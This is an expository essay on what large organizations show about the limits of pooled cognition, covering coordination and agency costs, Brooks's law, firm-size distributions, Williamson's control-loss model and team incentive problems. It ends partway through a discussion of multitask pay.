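# Large Organizations as Evidence on What Many Minds Can Achieve Together

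## What it means to pool minds and how the returns are measured

Aggregated cognition is the thinking that many people, or many AI systems, do within one organization or place. Firms, civil services, intelligence agencies, crash research programmes, trading houses and cities all depend on it, and each brings together far more skill than any one person has. Economists, psychologists, historians and political scientists have studied, mostly in separate literatures, what members gain by working together and whether those gains have a limit. If concentrating skilled minds brought unlimited power, whoever concentrated the most would pull ahead, use the winnings to hire more, and eventually run everything. No firm or agency has done so, though some writers argue that corporations are already superintelligences. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why one big firm does not carry on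 all production.

An organization can "win out" over its rivals in at least three senses. It may produce more in total, produce more per member, or hold power over them, meaning that it can take their customers or territory, or dictate terms to them, and they cannot do the same to it. A ministry of ten thousand may do more work than a bureau of fifty but less per official. Power depends on what the organizations are competing for as well as on how much they produce. A small lead is enough to win a race for a single contract, but even a large one may gain little in a trade with many scattered buyers.

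### The scaling exponent

A power law puts the returns to size into one number:

Y = A·N^β

Output can be modeled as Y = AN^β, where Y is output, N is the number of members, A is what one member would produce alone, and β is the scaling exponent. Doubling the membership multiplies output by 2^β. If β = 1, a hundred members produce a hundred times as much as one, so output per member stays the same. If β = 0.5, they produce ten times as much, so output per member is nine-tenths lower than for one member alone. If β = 4/3, they produce about 464 times as much, so output per member is higher than one member would produce alone.

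The exponent β describes only how output per member changes with size. An organization with β = 0.5 and a hundred times its rival's staff still produces ten times as much, which may be enough to defeat the rival. Better recruits or tools raise A but not β, unless they also change how members work together, so being the best staffed is different from being the largest. To estimate β, researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the formula into a straight line whose slope is β. The estimate describes the range of sizes in the data and may not hold outside it.

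### What the task demands

How much a group could gain depends first on the task. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks by how individual performances combine, and *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes his types. On an additive task, such as hauling a weight, the group's potential is the sum of what its members can do, so it grows in proportion to their number if they are equally able. On a disjunctive task, such as finding the answer to a problem, only one member needs to succeed. On a conjunctive task, such as getting a roped group of climbers past an overhang, every member must succeed.

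Suppose a hundred people work independently on a hard problem and each has a 2 percent chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent. Adding another hundred people raises it to 98 percent, so the first hundred provide most of the gain. Now suppose a hundred people each have a part to get right, each succeeds 99 percent of the time, and one failure ruins the whole. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or 37 percent, and with two hundred people it drops to 13 percent. Having very competent members is therefore not enough to make a large task of this kind, called a conjunctive task, likely to succeed. Dividing the work can sometimes solve this problem, as when strong climbers go first and fix ropes for the weak ones.

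These figures are potentials, meaning what the members would achieve if they combined their efforts perfectly. Real groups often fall short, even on disjunctive tasks, because they fail to recognize the right answer when a member has it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study by Torrance of three-man US Air Force crews. The crews failed to adopt the correct solution in a tenth of cases when the pilot had it before discussion began, and in a third of cases when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had it.

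### Shared errors

The 87 percent also assumed independence. People who trained at the same schools and read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, and the effective number of members measures how many independent judgements a group really contains. The correction comes from survey statistics (Leslie Kish, 1965), and Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply it to teams of AI systems. Take n estimates of some quantity, each with error variance σ², where the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. The average of m fully independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

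n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, ten members count as 3.6 and a hundred as 4.8. The figure never passes 1/ρ, which here is 5, however many more join. If ρ were 0.01, the same hundred would count as about 50. So an agency that wants better estimates may gain more from adding a few people who err differently than from adding many more analysts like the ones it has.

The formula concerns averages, but shared errors also affect the other task types, and sometimes they help. In a standard model of correlated successes (the beta-binomial), a correlation of 0.2 cuts the hundred problem-solvers' chance of finding an answer from 87 percent to about 24 percent, because they tend to get stuck on the same problems. The same correlation raises the chance that all hundred parts of the conjunctive task succeed from 37 percent to about 87 percent, because the failures are concentrated in fewer attempts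 at the task, leaving more attempts with none.

### Coordination cost and Brooks's law

Coordination cost is the time, lost information and errors that come from fitting members' work together, even when all of them want the same thing. Its most famous description comes from Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) objected to planning by the man-month because a project's cost is proportional to people multiplied by months, but its progress is not. Adding people speeds up work like reaping wheat, which they can divide without talking to each other, but it can't shorten work that must be done in a fixed sequence. Software can be divided, but its parts have to fit together. Someone must also train each newcomer, so the training effort grows in proportion to their number. If every part needs separate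 coordination with every other, the number of channels is n(n−1)/2, or 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred.

That count is a worst case. If the hundred people work in ten teams of ten and only the team leaders talk across teams, 495 channels remain. But whatever passes between teams must then go through leaders with limited attention. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, list this among the reasons human organizations have decreasing returns. They note that much knowledge is tacit and that each handoff compresses it into an incomplete summary.

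In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do a job of twelve man-months, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine man-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them. At least seven man-months of work then remain, and more once the team has re-divided the job, but the five people have only one month to do it. The project is as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks concluded, in what he called an outrageous oversimplification, that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later, a claim known as Brooks's law.

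Brooks thought a small team could be too slow to build a very large system. OS/360 took roughly 5,000 man-years. He imagined giving the job to ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and granted them another factor of seven for the communication they would avoid. They would still need ten years, by which time the product might be obsolete. A large team can therefore produce more by the date the product is needed, even though each member produces far less.

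Later researchers tried to measure the exponent on open-source software, where public records show who changed what and when, and got opposite answers. Sornette and colleagues (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, found β of about 4/3 for groups of five to a few hundred developers, so doubling a team multiplied its output by about 2.5. Two years later, Scholtes and colleagues examined 58 projects and, in the comparable analysis, found only exponents below 1. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that the two groups had studied different kinds of project. They said that the superlinear effect held up to 30 or 50 developers, and that Scholtes and colleagues had picked projects with more than 50.

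In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) reran each group's method on the other group's projects and found that the measuring procedures explained more of the gap than the choice of projects did. The Sornette group counted edited files in five-day windows. Gut and Goldman could reproduce its figures only by discarding every period whose slope failed a strict significance test, which removes slopes near zero. The Scholtes group measured how much text each edit changed and counted team members over 295-day windows. With this method, the first few days of a project strongly affected its slope.

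Later evidence tends to support Brooks. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger collection of projects. Gut and Goldman report that its results showed slight economies of scale below 20 contributors and diseconomies above that. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the 2022 study's central analysis with four different tools, and productivity fell as team size grew with all four. These studies are not experiments, and thriving projects attract developers, so any positive relationship between team size and output may arise partly because higher output leads to larger teams.

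### Pulling on a rope

Experiments can separate causes that project records mix together. The oldest are by Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who gathered his data in the 1880s and published them in 1913. Kravitz and Martin (1986) established these dates in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, after decades in which psychologists had known the study only at second hand. Ringelmann was mainly interested in how people push and pull loads, and group size was a side question. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) relays his figures: one man pulled 63 kg, three pulled 160 kg and eight pulled 248 kg. Pairs reached 93 percent of the sum of their individual pulls, groups of three 85 percent and groups of eight 49 percent.

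Steiner noticed that the group loses about a seventh of one man's pull for each pair of people in it. Taken literally, this rule implies that total pull peaks at seven or eight people and that fifteen would not move the rope at all, so it is unreliable beyond the group sizes measured. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, repeated the experiment with better apparatus and found that the decline levels off. Groups of two pulled at 91 percent of their potential, groups of three at 82 percent, and groups of six at 78 percent.

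Ringelmann attributed the loss mainly to poor coordination, with people not pulling at the same instant. Ingham and colleagues tested this by blindfolding subjects and placing confederates behind them who only pretended to pull. Each subject was actually pulling alone, so coordination could not fail, but his effort still fell to about 85 percent of its solo level when he believed that two or more others were helping. Comparison with the real groups of six suggests that reduced effort caused about 14 of the 22 points lost, though the two experiments used different people. Latané and colleagues raised another doubt. Confederates who were not pretending to pull stood and watched, so a subject who thought he was pulling alone also had the largest audience and may have tried harder because of it.

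Their own experiments used clapping and shouting. Groups of two, four and six produced 71, 51 and 40 percent of the sum of their members' solo sound pressures, so total sound pressure grew roughly as group size to the power of 0.5. This is little evidence about effort, because sound waves that are out of step add up only as the square root of the number of sources. People shouting at full strength would have produced 71, 50 and 41 percent. The second experiment gives better evidence. People wearing blindfolds and headphones held back when they believed others were shouting with them, even though they were shouting alone.

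Holding back is a small case of agency cost, the loss to a principal when the agent doing the work has his own aims and knows something the principal cannot see. Here the agent wants to save effort, and only he knows how hard he is trying. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck distinguish loafing because nobody can identify one's contribution, free-riding because it seems to make little difference, and slackening to avoid carrying the others. All of these get worse as a group grows. Agency and coordination costs may look identical in the output figures, but they need different remedies, because a clearer signal to pull helps willing people who are out of step but does not motivate someone who would rather not pull.

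### Coase's margin

These costs explain why output per member may fall as an organization grows, but not where growth stops, because an inefficient organization might still be the cheapest way to get something done. Coase starts with the costs of buying on a market instead, where a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to obey directions within certain limits. The firm saves on market dealings but takes on the cost of directing people.

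Coase argued that as a firm takes on more tasks, each further one tends to cost more to organize, and the manager makes more mistakes about where people and materials would be most useful. Both problems get worse when the tasks are farther apart or less alike, and when prices change often. The firm therefore grows until organizing one more task itself would cost as much as buying it on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize. Coase defined a firm's size as the number of transactions it directs, so headcount is only a rough measure of it. The limit on size also depends on the cost of using the market, so if contracts become cheaper to write, firms shrink even though their managers are no worse than before.

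In a toy economy modeled by Imas and colleagues, workers gain from dividing up tasks, steeply at first, but lose output to coordination as their numbers rise. With the values they chose, output per worker peaks at six workers. Twelve people working alone produce about 44 units, one firm of twelve produces 57.2, and two firms of six produce 59.5. The large firm produces 4 percent less than the two smaller firms combined, which is enough to keep it from forming under the model's perfect competition. Competition in real markets is less strict, and Coase explicitly set monopoly aside. He quotes the economist Frank Knight, who thought that the prospect of monopoly gain pushes firms to expand without limit, and that competition could survive only if growth made them less efficient.

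## Business firms: how large they get and what stops them

Coase explained why a firm must stop growing at some point, but his rule does not give the size at which it stops. Williamson recalls in *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988) that Coase later called the idea a tautology, which he defined as "a proposition that is clearly right". Data are needed to find the limit. If one size were best for most kinds of business, many firms should be close to that size and few should be far larger.

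### Counting firms by size

Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, used Census counts of the 4.8 million US firms that had employees in 1997, and found that they did not cluster around a particular size. The chance that a firm has more than s employees is roughly proportional to 1/s, a pattern called Zipf's law, so about a tenth as many firms have more than 1,000 employees as have more than 100. Adding up the size classes in his table gives 22,311 firms with at least 365 employees and 842 with at least 9,842. The second threshold is 27 times the first, and the first group has 26.5 times as many firms as the second. Zipf's law requires an exponent of 1, and Axtell's fitted exponents were 1.01 for employees and 1.04 for revenue.

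If Zipf's law held exactly, firms with 10 to 100 employees would together employ as many people as firms with 1,000 to 10,000. Teitelbaum and Axtell (2005) report in *Firm Size Dynamics of Industries* that the average firm had about 20 employees, but more than half had fewer than five.

The very largest firms are scarcer than the law predicts. It predicts about 31 firms with at least 27 times 9,842 employees, but the table has six, and none above 797,161. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, later used confidential Census records of all private non-farm employers and a more reliable method than fitting a line to logarithms. They found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, fits better than a pure power law, even in most slices of the upper tail. The best power law for the whole range had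 an exponent of about 0.6, which would produce far too many very large firms. This correction matters for estimating how much of the economy depends on its biggest firms, but it still doesn't point to a best size, because the fitted lognormal also peaks among the smallest firms. The lognormal also fitted better in manufacturing and services separately, but these are broad groups, so a narrower industry could have a best size that the totals hide.

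### How luck can produce giants

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed a model in which a firm's percentage growth is random and does not depend on its size. If S is size and ε a random number, then

S(next year) = S(this year) × (1 + ε)

Suppose sixteen firms start with 64 employees each, and in every period half the firms of each size double while the rest shrink by half. After four periods, one firm has 1,024 employees, four have 256, six have 64, four have 16 and one has 4. The largest firm employs 41 percent of all the workers, even though it was no better managed than the smallest.

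On its own, this process gives a lognormal distribution that gets wider every year. Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues (1997), in *Scaling Behavior in Economics*, found that the distribution for listed US manufacturers hardly changed between 1974 and 1993, so something must keep it from widening. One possible cause is a minimum firm size, with new small firms replacing those that shrink below it.

That small change is enough to give Zipf's law. Suppose that in each period a third of firms double in size and two thirds halve, so that the average firm above the minimum neither grows nor shrinks (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1). The number of firms in each size class stays steady only if as many firms move up to the next class as drop back from it. A third of the firms in the lower class move up and two thirds of those in the upper class move down, so the number of firms must halve with each doubling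 of size.

The economist Herbert Simon thought random-growth models fitted so well that he attacked the textbook idea of an optimal size, at which a firm's costs per unit are lowest. But Axtell (2006), in *Firm Sizes*, calls the models closer to fables than to credible explanations, because they contain no prices or profits and produce fluctuations unlike those of real firms. The models do show that the existence of a few enormous firms among millions of small ones is not, by itself, evidence that enormous size is efficient.

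Gibrat's law is also a test of whether the largest firms pull away from the rest. If size brought an advantage that compounded, large firms should grow faster in percentage terms than small ones. Amaral and colleagues found no significant link between a manufacturer's size and its average growth. A firm's chance of leaving the database, through merger, bankruptcy or a change of name, was also nearly the same at every size. Among the earlier studies they review, one that measured size by assets found slightly faster growth in larger firms, and two that measured it by employees found slightly slower growth. The manufacturers in Amaral and colleagues' sample were all listed companies, though, so the sample may lean towards successful firms.

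### What the swings in growth reveal

Gibrat's law fails more clearly in another respect, which is that the growth of large firms varies less from year to year. Stanley, Amaral and colleagues (1996), in *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies*, examined all listed US manufacturers between 1975 and 1991. Among firms of similar sales S, the spread of growth rates (their standard deviation, σ) falls as a power law:

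σ ∝ S^(−b)

The exponent b concerns how much growth fluctuates, unlike the scaling exponent β, which concerns how much each member produces. In their follow-up with data up to 1993, Amaral and colleagues estimated b at 0.20 for sales and 0.18 for employees, each with an error of 0.03.

Two extreme cases help interpret these values. If a firm consists of N equal units that grow or shrink independently, their ups and downs partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total change rises only as √N. The firm's size is proportional to N, so the standard deviation of its percentage change falls as 1/√N, and b = 1/2. If every unit instead does exactly what the head of the firm decides, the changes don't cancel. The total change is N times the change in one unit, so the standard deviation of the percentage change is the same at every size, and b = 0.

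Real firms lie between full independence and perfect coordination, and nearer to coordination. If a firm's 100 units were independent, its spread in growth rates would be a tenth of a single unit's. If they were perfectly coordinated, its spread would be the same as a single unit's. With b = 0.18, it is 44 percent, so the firm smooths out growth about as well as five independent units would. A firm of 10,000 units would do so about as well as 27.

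Buldyrev, Amaral and colleagues, in *Scaling behavior in economics*, the modelling half of the same project, explain the middle value by imperfect command. The head of the firm sets a policy, which passes down a tree in which each manager has z subordinates. Each manager follows the policy from above with probability Π and otherwise sets a new one for everyone below. In a firm with many levels,

b = −ln Π / ln z

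as long as Π is greater than 1/√z. Below that, the policies of the top have no statistical effect on the bottom, and b = 1/2. If b is 0.15, a value they treat as close to the data, managers with two subordinates each would follow their orders 90 percent of the time, and managers with ten would follow them 71 percent of the time. Those that deviate may not be doing any harm. Buldyrev and colleagues point out that a firm might want its middle managers to depart from an order when they know something that the top does not.

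The growth figures cannot show that command is the cause. Divisions of one firm often share customers, suppliers and a brand, and a recession may hit them all at once even if head office gives no orders. Stanley and colleagues thought organizational structure was a likelier explanation than production technology because makers of very different products follow the same law. But divisions share customers and face recessions in all industries too. Teitelbaum and Axtell found that among individual business locations that survived from 1998 to 1999, the spread of growth rates did not depend on size, so a large site was as likely to lay off a tenth of its workers as a small one. Larger firms may therefore be steadier mainly because they have more sites.

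### Williamson's control-loss model

In Buldyrev's tree, the probability that an order from the head survives to the bottom shrinks with every level. Thirty years earlier, Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, had based a theory of the limits to firm size on a similar loss that compounds across levels. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out Williamson's argument at length. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing firm must eventually add a layer. Information going up and instructions coming down then pass through one more person, who may garble them. The top manager also has no spare attention, and can take in news from the new parts of the firm only by giving up detail about the old ones.

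Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person reproduced a story or picture from the previous person's version. In one chain, eighteen people in turn redrew an owl, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Such distortion can happen without anyone being dishonest or lazy, so control loss is in this respect a coordination problem, though Williamson expected it to be worse where subordinates also have aims of their own.

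If each subordinate carries out the same fraction a of what their superior intends, and nobody repairs earlier losses, a firm with n levels carries out a^(n−1) of what the top level intended, because instructions are handed down n − 1 times. With a = 0.9, a firm with seven levels carries out 0.9^6, or about 53 percent.

To find the best size, Williamson compared this loss with the gain from having more workers. If each manager supervises s people, the bottom level has s^(n−1) production workers. Measured in units of what one fully controlled worker makes, their output is

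Q = (as)^(n−1)

Let P be the price of a unit of output, r its cost in materials and other non-wage inputs, w the wage of a production worker, and k the ratio of pay at each level to pay at the level below. Adding up the wages of all levels gives approximately w·sⁿ/(s − k). The firm's surplus is then

(P − r)(as)^(n−1) − w·sⁿ/(s − k)

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best number of levels:

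n* = 1 + (1/ln a) · ln[ (w/(P − r)) · (s/(s − k)) · (ln s/ln(as)) ]

Suppose a perfectly controlled worker produces output worth 100 dollars after the cost of materials and earns 50 dollars. Each manager supervises ten people and earns one and a half times as much as each of them. Supervision then raises the wage bill to about 58.80 dollars per production worker. With a = 0.9, the formula gives the following results.

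| Levels | Production workers | Output per worker | Surplus per worker | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | $72.90 | $14.10 | $14,100 |
| 5 | 10,000 | $65.60 | $6.80 | $67,900 |
| 6 | 100,000 | $59.00 | $0.20 | $22,600 |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | $53.10 | −$5.70 | −$5.7 million |

The best firm has five levels, since n must be a whole number. Its surplus per worker is less than half that of the four-level firm, but it has ten times as many workers. At seven levels the firm would lose money on everyone it employs.

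The limit is extremely sensitive to a. If subordinates carry out 95 percent of intentions instead of 90, and nothing else changes, the best size for a firm is eleven levels and ten billion production workers, more than the world's population. So the model offers a reason firms might stop growing, but predicting where they stop requires measuring a to within a few percentage points. Other limits, such as the number of customers, would stop a firm long before it reached that size.

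Some economists have disputed that the losses must limit a firm's size. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that if employees cannot tell when their boss is checking on them, adding levels does not limit size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this and cite a mathematical refutation by Camacho and White. They also defend the assumption that losses multiply, arguing that an instruction garbled at one level is unlikely to be corrected at the next. That seems fair for a spoken message, but firms also have written rules, as well as audits and accounts that reach the top without passing through every layer. A head office that leaves most decisions to its divisions also has fewer instructions to pass down.

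van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn themselves go further than Williamson and argue that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation a boss asks a subordinate for information, gives orders that depend on the answer, and then asks again, with some garbling each time. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs of 100 periods. But it did not collapse in their first version, where the quality of an answer was proportional to the quality of the question. The two then made answers worsen faster than questions, by raising the quality of the question to the power 1.2, because they thought the first result was unrealistic. This is weak support for inevitable failure, since the result depends on an exponent they chose themselves.

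### Four sources of bureaucratic failure

By 1975 Williamson had a wider account, which Canbäck (2003), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, summarizes under four headings.

- Atmospheric consequences: employees in specialized jobs find it hard to see the purpose of the whole or their own small part in it, and become less committed.
- Bureaucratic insularity: senior managers answer less to shareholders and to the lower ranks, and can pursue their own benefit.
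- Incentive limits: large firms tend to reward tenure and position instead of merit, partly because big bonuses for subordinates may threaten senior managers.
- Communication distortion: the garbling between layers that the 1967 model describes.

The last is mainly a coordination cost, while the others are largely agency costs. Influence activity, employees' efforts to sway decisions in their own favour, is also largely an agency cost.

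Large firms do not obviously have to suffer from any of these. In *Whence Scale Diseconomies*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson considers a dozen companies, each with its own chief executive, published accounts and performance pay, that merge into one firm. If each division manager keeps the same accounts and pay, and the new chief executive intervenes only when coordination would clearly help, the merged firm should do at least as well as the dozen did. If large firms do worse, either divisions cannot reproduce the conditions of separate firms or chief executives choose not to let them. Hanson found the second more plausible, because a chief executive who rarely intervenes has little to do and is hard to justify paying more than the division managers. In that case, the limit comes from what the people at the top want, and better communication would do little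 to raise it.

### Canbäck's test

Canbäck tried to measure all four sources at once, using 784 listed US manufacturers with sales above $500 million in 1998. His five hypotheses were that bureaucratic failure increases with size, that it harms performance, that large firms have economies of scale, that these economies raise their profitability, and that two features reduce the harm from bureaucratic failure. The first is a multidivisional structure, in which divisions run daily operations and head office concentrates on larger questions. The second is asset specificity, roughly the degree to which a firm's activities depend on skills and equipment that are worth more inside it than elsewhere.

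Canbäck expected a simple comparison of large and small firms to show little. For example, if size cuts a firm's production costs by 8 percent and bureaucracy adds 7 percent, profits hardly vary with size even though both effects are substantial. He therefore used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates several linked relationships together, including some between quantities that nobody observes directly.

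He reports that the results confirmed all five hypotheses. Insularity and incentive limits most clearly harmed performance (both p < 0.1%), while the evidence on atmospheric consequences was weaker (p < 10%). Bureaucratic failure reduced growth more than profitability, and economies of scale mostly helped profitability. The effect of communication distortion was inconclusive (p = 21%), so the test did not confirm the mechanism of Williamson's 1967 model.

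Canbäck's measures are too indirect for his results to settle much. He measured atmospheric consequences by labour cost per employee, which he had for only 146 of the 784 firms. High pay could mean that a firm has to compensate unhappy workers, but it could also mean that its workers are skilled. He measured incentive limits by research spending as a share of sales, which is far higher in pharmaceuticals than in steel regardless of incentives. He measured communication distortion by the number of levels in the hierarchy, which shows only how many chances there were for messages to be garbled.

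Some of the measures also rise with size almost by definition. A larger workforce needs more levels of management unless each manager supervises more people. Canbäck measured economies of scale as fixed cost squared, divided by sales. If fixed costs are the same fraction of sales in every firm, the figure doubles when sales double, even if no firm gains anything from being large. So the data were likely to support the first two hypotheses whether or not the theory was right. The data also come from a single period. An older firm with long-serving managers may grow slowly because its market has matured.

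### Large firms have gained ground

Canbäck also argued more broadly that costs must eventually turn upwards. He wrote that no US business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy, and that concentration in US manufacturing had changed little or declined over much of the century. The claim about employees soon went out of date, so any ceiling on headcount must be above a million. Teitelbaum and Axtell put Wal-Mart at about a million in 2005. Walmart reported about 2.1 million employees worldwide and Amazon about 1.56 million in their annual reports of early 2025.

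Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the largest 1 percent of US corporations held about 70 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 percent in the 2010s. The share held by the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent. Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale after that. It also rose more in industries where technology and economies of scale became more important. This is hard to reconcile with the view that large firms had already reached the size at which bureaucracy cancels any further gain. The top 1 percent still includes tens of thousands of corporations, so the rise does not show that a single firm is taking over.

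Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that sales in US industries became concentrated in fewer firms between 1982 and 2012. They argue that new technology and global competition let the most productive firms take more of each market. These superstar firms have high profit margins and pay out a smaller share of their revenue in wages, so labour's share of national income falls as they expand. Sales became concentrated more than employment did, so a leading firm can sell much more without employing many more people.

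### Separating minds from capital and market power

Canbäck's objection to simple comparisons also applies in the other direction, because something other than pooled thinking may make a large firm productive. Suppose that output depends on members N and capital K as

Y = A·N^0.7·K^0.3

Doubling the staff with the same equipment then raises output by only 62 percent. If larger firms also have more capital per person, so that K grows as N^1.2, a researcher who compares output with headcount alone will find an exponent of 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.2, or 1.06. Working in larger groups will seem to make people more productive, when they actually have more equipment per person. A brand creates a similar problem, since a firm can spread its cost over any number of sales. Market power also distorts the figures when revenue is used to measure output, because a firm that can raise its prices by 10 percent without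 losing customers gets 10 percent more revenue without producing more.

Headcount is also a poor measure of how many minds a firm combines. Most people at Walmart and Amazon work in stores, warehouses and delivery, where staff at different sites can do much the same work with little need to confer. In Brooks's comparison, this is closer to harvesting wheat than to building an operating system. A retailer can open its thousandth store without anyone solving a problem a thousand times as hard, so a workforce of two million is not evidence that two million people can think together productively.

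Data on firm size are better for ruling out extreme claims than for explaining why firms stop growing. Walmart has about 1.6 million employees in the United States, or roughly one in a hundred American workers, after decades in which it could borrow, hire and buy other companies. Any advantages it gained from size have not compounded into control of the labour market, let alone the economy. But these figures could describe either a firm that has grown too complex for its managers or one that has run out of customers. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining how firms divide money among their divisions and who influences those decisions.

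## Conflicting interests inside conglomerates and the Soviet planned economy

Messages can get garbled as they pass through a hierarchy even when everyone wants the same thing, but usually people want different things. A worker may want an easier day, and a division manager may want money that another division could use better. Conflicts like these cause agency costs, and in one simple case economists can calculate how these costs grow with the number of members.

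### Dividing what a team produces

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), by the Finnish economist Bengt Holmström, concerns a team whose members can see what they have produced together but not how hard anyone else worked. In the simplest version, each of n members chooses an effort e, output is the sum of the efforts, and effort costs the person making it e²/2. If they share the output equally, member i ends up with

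(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n − eᵢ²/2

An extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, but the member who makes it receives only 1/n of that. Since the marginal cost of effort is eᵢ, each member stops at an effort of 1/n. The team as a whole gets the entire extra unit, so it would do best if everyone chose an effort of 1. Ten people who could produce 10 units together therefore produce 1, the same as one of them would alone. A hundred people also produce 1, so the scaling exponent is zero even though nobody has trouble coordinating.

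Dividing the output in some other way doesn't solve the problem, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the general proof. Since nobody can tell who slacked, a drop in output has to reduce every member's pay enough to deter that member from causing it. When everyone is working at the best level, a member who lets output fall by a dollar saves effort worth about a dollar, so each member's pay must fall by about that much. In a team of ten, total pay must therefore fall by about ten dollars, but a team that divides exactly what it produces has only one dollar less to share.

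An owner who does none of the work can break this constraint. Suppose the owner of a ten-person team promises to pay each member 0.6 units if output reaches 10 units and nothing if it falls short. Working at the best level costs each member 0.5. Anyone who slacks saves at most 0.5 and loses 0.6, so everyone works as long as they expect the others to. The owner keeps the remaining 4 units if the team reaches 10, and all of the output if it falls short.

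That last feature is also a weakness, as Eswaran and Kotwal pointed out in 1984. If output comes to 9.9, the owner pays nobody and keeps 9.9 instead of 4, so the owner would gain by secretly paying one member to slack. In *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, Rasmusen (1987) showed that such contracts do not generally produce the best effort from people who dislike risk. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output, and that US survey data on workers fitted this.

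Better measurement can help even without an owner. *Joint Production in Teams* considers output with several dimensions, such as quantity and quality. A team of n members who share everything they make can then generally get full effort if the number of dimensions exceeds the total number of choices the members make, divided by n − 1. If ten members each make one choice, the threshold is 10/9, so two dimensions are usually enough. The ten-person team fails completely only when its members see just a single total.

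### Lobbying the head office

An owner or head office with power over pay and budgets gives members a new reason to spend effort influencing its decisions. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). They asked why a head office can't step in when that would help and otherwise leave its divisions alone, a puzzle that Hanson's merger of a dozen companies raises. Their answer is that the power to make useful interventions is also the power to make harmful ones, and people who would benefit from some of the harmful ones will work to bring them about. They argue that this influence activity hurts the organisation even if the people at the top are honest and competent.

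A head office can't stop the lobbying by promising to ignore it, because the promise wouldn't be credible. Suppose it announces that it will promote whoever is most productive, so that people concentrate on their current jobs. When a post falls vacant, the most productive person may not be the best suited to it, and the firm will then want to choose someone better qualified. Employees foresee this and spend time on their qualifications instead of their work. The head office also needs information about each division, often from the people its decisions will affect.

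A model of contests that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980 gives a rough estimate of how much effort lobbying could waste. In the model, n managers compete for a budget worth V to whoever gets it, and each manager's chance of winning equals their share of all the lobbying. Each manager then puts in lobbying effort worth V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n. That total is half the budget's value with two managers and 90 percent of it with ten. The model assumes that lobbying produces nothing useful, so it overstates the waste if managers have to explain good projects to win.

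Firms can reduce the waste by limiting how much people gain from influencing decisions. Milgrom and Roberts point to Japanese firms, which promoted largely by seniority and paid people of the same age similar wages, so employees could take part in decisions without having much to gain from the outcome. Some universities make each school cover its costs from its own revenue, which gives a dean less reason to complain that another school gets more. Such rigid rules can be worth having even when they plainly give the wrong result, as when a firm that promotes by seniority passes over the best candidate, or a university can't easily move one school's money to a better use.

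Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, ran into the problem after it bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980. It had decided to run Houston as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to apply the same pay standard to everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34 percent of its managers, 25 percent of its exploration specialists and 19 percent of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer maintain it as a distinct unit. Milgrom and Roberts could not say whether other divisions had demanded equal treatment or Tenneco's executives had thought the bonuses too generous, but Houston would have faced neither problem as an independent company.

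### Paying for what can be counted

Bonuses like Houston's work best when one number measures most of what a job is for. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a firm might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and employees respond strongly to bonuses. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the example of a salesperson whose work affects both the quantity sold and the firm's reputation. The firm can count sales exactly but can only guess at its reputation from customer feedback.

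If the job had a single task, the best share of its value to pay as commission would be

α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″)

where r is how much the employee dislikes risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and c″ is how steeply the cost of effort rises. Sales have no noise, so on their own they would earn a commission of 100 percent. Suppose that c″ = 1 and that reputation is so hard to measure that rσ² = 4. On its own it would earn 20 percent.

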